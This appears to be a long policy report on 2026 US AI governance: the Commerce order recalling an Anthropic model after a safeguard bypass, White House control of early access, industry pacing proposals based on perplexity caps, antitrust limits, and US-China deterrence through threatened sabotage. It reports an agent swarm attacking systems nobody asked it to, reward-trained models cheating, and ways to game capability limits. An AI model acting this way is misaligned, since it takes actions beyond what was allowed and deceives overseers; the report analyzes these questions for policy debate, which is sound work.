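Anthropic warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release one, because no known safeguard is perfect. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites a report that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models. The suspicion became less convincing two weeks later, when the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

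Anthropic accepted a government veto in principle. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei had called two days before the order for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for government power to block models that failed. He also asked for protection against political favoritism. The proposal served Anthropic's interests, since a general rule would have bound its competitors too. But it would also have given the company a standard it could try to meet in advance, which the letter did not.

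### From one order to a general practice

On 26 June, the day Mythos became partly available again, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch and was limiting access at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

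The government thus delayed the broad launch for 12 days without issuing an order. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary path. Using those tools once, against Anthropic, had made the threat believable to other companies. A company that gives in to a threat also has no order to challenge in court.

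In July CNBC reported that the White House was approving the lists of organizations that received new models early. These included partners in Anthropic's Glasswing program and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. The companies had previously chosen their own partners, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

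Early access can give a bank several weeks to repair its software before attackers get a similar model. It can also give a company a head start on its competitors. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the Trump administration, imagines officials approving access for the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart before an election, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. Outsiders could not easily detect such favoritism while the criteria and lists remain secret. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement "opaque, almost vibes-based", in a remark repeated by PYMNTS, a business news site.

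In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that Trump's June order called for, but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

That month Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on AI. The force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton also oversees the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret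 scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei did not name them.

### The request about cryptography

By December the dispute was over the power to do research. The encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

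On 2 December, three of the agencies, including the NSA, had issued a public statement saying they found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions may be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

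In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. By mid-2027, they will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that the weaknesses do not affect.

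Secrecy about the details is easier to defend here than secrecy about the rules for releasing models. Publishing the weaknesses now would help attackers while most of the internet still relies on the old encryption. But the government would struggle to enforce a pause. An export licence does not stop American employees from doing research inside an American company, and officials cannot easily see what a model is working on unless the company shows them. The companies also have a reason to continue, since each may expect competitors, including Chinese ones, to find the same weaknesses.

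### Users and governments abroad

British officials had tested Fable's safeguards before launch but had no recognized role in the decision to withdraw it. The shutdown weakened allies' cyber defenses, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first organizations to regain Mythos were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the United States and abroad.

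An Indian company that had built its work around Fable lost access overnight. Kohli (2026) saw the shutdown as a warning and concluded, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that countries need AI under their own control. Christakis (2026) replied, in *The Anthropic episode*, that the order was probably a response to a security problem and not a deliberate move against Europe or other allies. American users were also cut off, which supports that reading. But whatever its motive was in June, Washington can still cut off foreign users, so a company in Mumbai or Paris has to plan for that.

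Foreign customers had little influence over the settlement. Anthropic lost the fees they would have paid, but it did not bear the full losses from their interrupted work, and Commerce bore none of them. The two parties could therefore agree to terms that seemed to do little harm to either of them but caused large losses for everyone else. Spencer Fane advises customers to include a right to prompt notice in their contracts and to have a substitute model ready.

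Foreign buyers can also find other suppliers over time. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, recalls that strict limits on satellites and night-vision equipment encouraged other countries to develop their own. He also warns that loose controls let technology leak to China, and he sees no good solution.

### What a statute would change

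Just Security argued after Trump's June order that the executive branch could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Lawmakers have introduced early bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

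An emergency response could be just as fast under a statute. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft type by emergency order, and a federal appeals court can review the decision. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Department suspend a model immediately for ten days, but require the department to show evidence to a judge for any extension. Under such a rule, the June order would have expired on 22 June unless Commerce had persuaded a judge to extend it. Passing the statute would be slow, however, and any technical threshold in it could soon be out of date.

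A statute could also let officials keep a bypass technique classified while requiring them to publish the standard for suspending a model and the steps for restoring it, which companies need to know. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He has a point, because fixed rules can miss a new danger, but a temporary emergency power would cover that case.

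The right to appeal would probably bring less relief than its supporters hope. Anthropic got Fable back in 18 days by negotiating, while its lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation were still unfinished after eight months. But officials who expect a judge to read their evidence have to write it down. Judge Lin could check the Pentagon's reasons against a written record, whereas Commerce never had to produce one for its case against Fable.

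## Rival companies' attempts to agree on the pace of development

The Commerce Department could hold back individual models, but it had no means of slowing the research behind all of them. In 2026 several heads of leading AI companies said publicly that this research was moving too fast for safety work to keep up, but each was under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI had foreseen this problem in 2018 and promised to stop competing if a careful rival was about to win the race.

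### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

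OpenAI's charter does not specify who judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to receive the promised help, so the decision fell to OpenAI, which stood to lose much of its business by saying yes. A rival would have struggled to sue for that help because it had signed no contract and given nothing in return. OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger during the 2023 fight over Altman, but there is no public sign that the directors were invoking the charter's promise.

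OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as one of the ways the company had tied its incentives to a good outcome. In April 2026, OpenAI issued new principles without the promise, according to Euronews (2026). It also dropped the AGI clause from its contract with Microsoft that month. Altman wrote the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. The promise had instead favored a single project with its rivals' help.

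The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the promise has no practical force because OpenAI could replace it without anyone's consent, and has done so.

### How a race erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the kind of race that OpenAI feared. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

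A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has capability 1.4, team B has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A took every precaution, its speed would be 0.4. B could beat that with safety just under 0.8. Winning this way would be worth almost 0.8 to B, while a safe victory by A would be worth only 0.5. A therefore has to cut its precautions, and B responds by cutting its own. This continues until A's safety falls to 0.4. B could still draw level by lowering its safety to 0.2, but winning that way would be worth 0.2 to B, the same as it already expects from letting A win (0.4 × 0.5). A wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.6.

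When both teams know everything, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A's lead is 0.2, so at full enmity (1) its safety would be only 0.2 and the risk would be 0.8. A would take every precaution only if enmity were 0.2 or less.

Both teams would do better if each took every precaution than they do in this race. A would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while B's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But B would gain by secretly breaking an agreement to take every precaution, and A knows it, so the commitment problem arises again. A binding promise like the one in OpenAI's charter would solve it by taking B out of the race.

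The danger also depends on the number of teams and on what they know. Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
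| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, each of *n* teams sets its safety at 2 ÷ (*n* × *e*), capped at 1. Each team is less likely to win when there are more teams, so it gives up less by making its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, sets its safety at *c* ÷ (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), also capped at 1, so weak teams take the largest risks.

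Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that a small cut in precautions could decide the race. A team that knows neither capability expects differences in skill to matter more than a small cut. Ignorance is the safest state in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They conclude that danger rises with information, but knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, two teams with enmity of 0.5 face a 56% risk when each knows only its own capability and 42% when they know both.

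These results depend on the assumptions that only one team can win, that precautions always slow development, and that teams choose once and cannot make a binding deal. Real companies release models every few months, watch one another and can respond. Several of them can also make money at the same time, which should reduce the loss from coming second.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that precautions can also help a company compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies soon take an interest in it. If safety attracts staff and customers, the model overstates the competitive disadvantage of precautions. But Amodei admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

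### From a petition to a lawsuit

In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so people who thought a slowdown premature could also sign.

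The statement's signatories included Amodei; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A company that would slow down if others did will keep racing if it thinks no other company is willing to slow down.

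On 6 September, Pachocki went further. He argued that companies had not solved alignment and monitoring (making AI systems do what people intend, and watching whether they do) well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. Six days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

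Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. For the second, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally discuss limits.

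Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all responded favorably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman added that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. He was right about work that a company can do alone, such as improving its tests or delaying its own model, but Amodei was asking about a limit that each company would accept only if its rivals did too.

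On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, largely through their public exchange of 12 September, and that the agreement would leave subscribers with worse products for their money. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

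The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman later cited the accord as a basis for companies to discuss common standards. The Paris Call, which ten companies signed in November, set no common limits on risk either.

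On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become, and move each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They wanted to measure capability by perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that they named no outside verifier or government overseer.

### Perplexity as a limit

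A language model reads text one fragment at a time and gives every possible next fragment a probability. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts the fragments that actually follow, so a lower score is better. Suppose the model gave the right fragment a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

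Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction drives most other progress in AI, and published OpenAI's figures. According to the Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

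Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A further drop of 0.1 would take more than four years at the old rate but under eight months at the new one. If companies spend a year negotiating a limit, they may pass it before they reach an agreement.

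A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the AGI threshold in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, because a company can calculate perplexity before it has a product to sell. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would commit not to cross a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His essay did not specify that milestone, which could be as hard to define as AGI.

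Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. In this stage, which comes after pretraining, developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. This can greatly improve the model's reasoning without changing its pretraining loss.

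oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, sets the two measures side by side. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) and yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat for them.

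Two other comparisons support his criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart, so a cap would hardly have affected most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. By that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to the leading companies, which would work harder on the other stages if a cap blocked pretraining.

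A company gaming a limit on pre-training perplexity would, unusually, want a worse score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it meets any limit. An auditor would easily spot that trick. Subtler ones include training on data that worsens the score without reducing the model's abilities, changing how the model splits text into fragments, or training it to predict several fragments at once.

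Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. They would also need a common test, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own unpublished code and the results are not comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily. They support the proposal despite its faults because they think a poor first standard can improve, provided that someone other than the companies judges compliance.

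Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. This would cover far more of what people fear, but it would also give companies more to dispute, since they would have to agree on how to measure each one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise treats progress in monitoring and AI's share of the work on new models as at least as important as the usual scores.

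### When a rival can believe a promise

A company that agrees to wait needs to know whether it would notice a rival cheating, how quickly it could respond, and how much the rival would have gained by then. If the company would find out within a month and could resume its own work immediately, the rival would gain about a month's lead, which may be too little to justify wrecking the agreement. If the company would find out only when the rival released a product, the lead could be decisive.

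Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could observe a training run in progress, which rivals cannot do from outside. But if a company can dismiss its evaluators or choose what they see, it has mostly promised to behave well only while they are there. Rivals would have more reason to trust the evaluators if they had a say in choosing them and if the evaluators' contracts let them report a breach without the company's permission.

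The race model suggests that evaluators should report breaches without telling each company how capable its rivals are, because a company that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. Pachocki recognized that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. An evaluator could instead confirm that a model is within the limit without disclosing by how much.

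Accepting a loss also makes a company's intentions more believable. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Such a pause is better evidence than a pledge that requires no sacrifice, but it shows only what OpenAI was willing to do in September. The company could change its mind, as it did about the charter.

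A long pause can also make cheating more tempting. Larsen and colleagues describe an overhang, a stock of better training methods that companies have discovered but not yet used. After six months at the recent rate of progress, the unused methods could lower loss by about 0.08, more than the industry leader achieved in three years at the old rate. The first company to use them could jump ahead. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as large training runs, although an auditor can count chips more easily than track new ideas.

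### What competition law permits

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of any justification. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint promise to delay better products resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts often treat as illegal regardless of justification.

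Safety may not be a strong defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense, saying in effect that the argument belonged before Congress. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

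The law allows considerable cooperation. Companies can lobby together, so the July petition was legally safe. They can publish safety research and, with some care, develop common tests. Each company may also set its own limit for its own reasons. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit have to prove an actual agreement, and executives' public praise for a rival's essay does not clearly amount to one.

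A conditional promise such as "we will wait if you wait" gives each company a reason to keep its word, but it also gives a plaintiff strong evidence of an illegal agreement. Kaplan described Pachocki's plan as one in which each company would individually adopt common limits. That approach carries less legal risk, but any company could abandon its limit without breaking any obligation to the others.

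Government guidance would help somewhat. The federal agencies have withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors and asked for comments on possible replacements, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. An article in Lawfare proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Even with such a promise, customers could still sue, and those who win antitrust cases can collect three times their damages.

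Congress could give companies real protection from antitrust law, as it has before. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims, but officials must supervise their meetings. Whether an agreement to slow development would qualify as national defense is uncertain, and an administration that wants companies to press ahead has little reason to sponsor one.

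### Who gains from a slowdown

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out more specifically that Amodei was proposing a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a statement that would help plaintiffs in an antitrust case.

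Whether the leading company benefits depends on the kind of limit. A cap on capability, which Pachocki proposed, stops the leader first. A company six months behind can keep improving until it reaches the same cap, so the leader loses its advantage. A limit on the *rate* of progress keeps companies roughly the same distance apart, which benefits the leader. Amodei's November principles for legislation include speed limits, which he justifies as a way to prevent AI from improving itself without control. That may be a good reason, but a company in second place would want to know how the limits apply to companies that are catching up.

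Leading companies may all gain from such an agreement at the expense of customers and newcomers. They would spend less on competing with one another, and each could sell its existing models for longer before better ones replaced them. A start-up might be unable to afford the evaluators and audits. This does not show that the danger is invented. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety, so the two sides in that lawsuit disagree less about the danger than about who should decide what to do.

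A pacing agreement can both improve safety and benefit incumbents, and how much it does each depends on its terms. Congress or a regulator could require companies to publish the limits, exempt small developers that are far below them, and let an independent body decide when to raise them. The rules could also forbid the companies from discussing prices or customers with each other. Companies that wanted the agreement only for safety would lose little by accepting these conditions.

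Even a fair agreement among American companies would delay development for only a limited time. Chinese developers would not be party to it, and their best models are only months behind the leading American ones. If a Chinese company exceeded the cap, the American companies would press for permission to do the same. Whether Amodei's second step could last would then depend on his third, an understanding with governments that no American court or agency can bind.

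## Two rival states when one may soon hold a decisive system

American companies that disagree over a slowdown can end up in court, and the Commerce Department can order any of them to wait. No one has that power over both the United States and China. If either country expected the other to build a system that would settle every later dispute in the builder's favor, it could accept that outcome, negotiate over it, or try to stop the project by force.

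Writers on security call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Even a state with a stronger army would have this advantage only if it could reduce the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any AI system could make this possible, but a rival government might act on the possibility alone.

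### How a fast shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants

Fearon listed shifts in power among the reasons that bargains fail. Powell worked out how large a shift must be to cause war. In his model, two states divide a benefit in every period, and either can go to war at any time. War destroys part of the benefit but gives the winner the rest permanently. Nobody can enforce the states' promises about later periods. Each knows the other's strength and aims, but they will still fight if power is about to shift by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting.

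Suppose today's benefit is worth 100 and the whole future is worth 400. State A will soon have a decisive AI system, and state B will not. If B attacks now, it wins everything with probability 0.5 and loses 20 in the fighting, so it expects 0.5 × 500 − 20 = 230. A would expect the same from a war today. Once A has the system, B's chance of winning falls to 0.05. B would then expect 0.05 × 400 − 20 = 0 from war, so A could take the entire future and B would gain nothing by fighting.

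To prevent an attack, A has to offer B at least 230. It can hand over 100 today, but it would have to promise the other 130 for later, when it would gain by keeping it. B foresees this and attacks. If an outside authority could guarantee each state half of everything, both would get 250 instead of 230. A would gladly give up its freedom to break the deal, because that freedom is why B attacks.

In Powell's terms, the bargaining surplus is 500 − 230 − 230 = 40. A's payoff from fighting rises from 230 today to 0.95 × 400 − 20 = 360 once it has the system, a shift of 130. Even if A later gave B the 40 the two would save by not fighting then, B would get only 140 by waiting.

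A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the new system cut B's chance of winning only to 0.4, B's future would be worth 140, and A could avoid war by giving B 90 of today's 100. A slow shift is also safer, because A can compensate B in every period while A's lead grows.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't limit its own future strength, as states have done by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programs. In the example, if A built the weaker system that leaves B a chance of 0.4 and gave B enough to prevent war, A would have 10 today and 260 later, 40 more than it expects from war. But A would have to convince B that it had not secretly built the stronger system.

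Better information can make war more likely. Powell points out that in the 1930s British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. As they grew more certain of his aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, war became more likely, because they would rather fight than grant what he wanted.

B will rarely be certain that A's system will be decisive. Let *q* be the probability B assigns to this. If the system is not decisive, the odds stay even and B's future is worth 0.5 × 400 − 20 = 180. If A gives B all of today's benefit, waiting is worth 100 + 180 × (1 − *q*) to B, which is more than the 230 B expects from war if *q* is below about 0.28.

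| B's estimate that the system will be decisive (*q*) | What B expects from the future | Least that A must give B today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 162 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 144 | 86 |
| 0.28 | About 130 | About 100 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 140, which is more than there is |

With these numbers, B attacks even if it thinks A's system will probably not be decisive. A government can therefore be alarmed by the boldest forecasts about superintelligence even if it thinks they are probably wrong.

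Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may attack because arming forever to deter a rival would cost more than fighting one war to remove the threat. A government that had to match each of its rival's new AI systems indefinitely might reason the same way.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states rely on a threat short of war, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If each state expected its rivals to disable any project that would give it sole control of superintelligence, none would attempt one. The rivals might begin by secretly sabotaging training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort.

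The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM therefore works even if the victim never learns who stopped its project.

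They also think sabotage is feasible today. The largest data centers give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

In the example, successful sabotage would keep the odds even and B's future worth 180. Suppose B loses nothing by attempting sabotage and A has already given it all of today's benefit. If B must choose between sabotage and war, it prefers sabotage only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 72%. B could also try sabotage first and go to war if that fails, but it would have to discover the failure before A's system was ready.

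This would be difficult for B's spies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's inventors admit. Satellite photographs of a data center don't show how capable the model inside is. Outsiders did not know about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model until the company disclosed it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can watch for one activity in particular, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human researchers involved. They add that a threat can work without being precise. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

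This comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while AI companies are gradually handing over research to their models and outsiders will not see when people stop making the decisions. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster.

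In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They point out that a state that stops its own project loses it, and sabotage would do nothing worse, so the state may as well carry on and hope to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting a project against sabotage takes money and time away from research, and that a state which ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. Both effects would help B by slowing A down or exposing it, but they would not deter A.

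Mazarr argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither power could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That may overstate what an attacker needs to do, since spoiling one important training run could be enough. But once training is over, A can copy the weights to many places, and destroying the data center that produced them achieves little. B therefore has to act before then, while it is least sure what A is building.

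Mazarr worries more that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoia and misread what they saw. He and his colleagues call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Hendrycks and Khoja are partly right, because intelligence agencies will prepare to sabotage foreign data centers whatever the official doctrine is. They want governments to make this rivalry less dangerous by discussing thresholds, starting with mild measures, and letting each side check what the other is doing. But a government that has publicly promised to attack at a threshold will find it harder to hold back when the evidence is unclear.

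MAIM could also become less stable as AI improves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer mutual deterrence to a race because it would slow both sides. But they warn that better surveillance and computer security might one day make covert sabotage impossible, which would leave states with only missiles to threaten each other with.

*Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants a halt to superintelligence research, points out that a state coercing its rival to limit AI development must also limit its own. Otherwise it is only trying to win the race by other means. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models such a race between the United States and China as a game. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when the two states choose only once, each does better by sabotaging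 the other, whatever its rival does. Both therefore commit sabotage, whereas MAIM's supporters hope that threatening it will make it unnecessary.

### Demonstrated restraint

Patell and Guest propose that the United States instead try to reduce its rivals' fears by showing that it would not use a decisive system to threaten another country's survival. They call such a use "trampling". They argue that this restraint is in the United States' own interest, because even a war it won would be extremely damaging. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

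A promise of restraint does not have to be fully convincing. B has reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive system is possible, that A will get one first, and that A would use it against B. Suppose B gives each claim a probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier ones are true. Their product, *q*, is then about 0.34, and B attacks. If A's conduct lowers the last probability to 0.5, *q* falls to about 0.25 and B can wait. The reassurance might not need to last forever either, since B may expect to catch up.

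Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may look trivial once it has a decisive system. The type-shift problem is that the country's intentions may change, because new people take office or power changes those already in it. Sutskever and Brockman had the same worry about Musk in 2017.

States usually make promises believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest sort these costly signals into four kinds.

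| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
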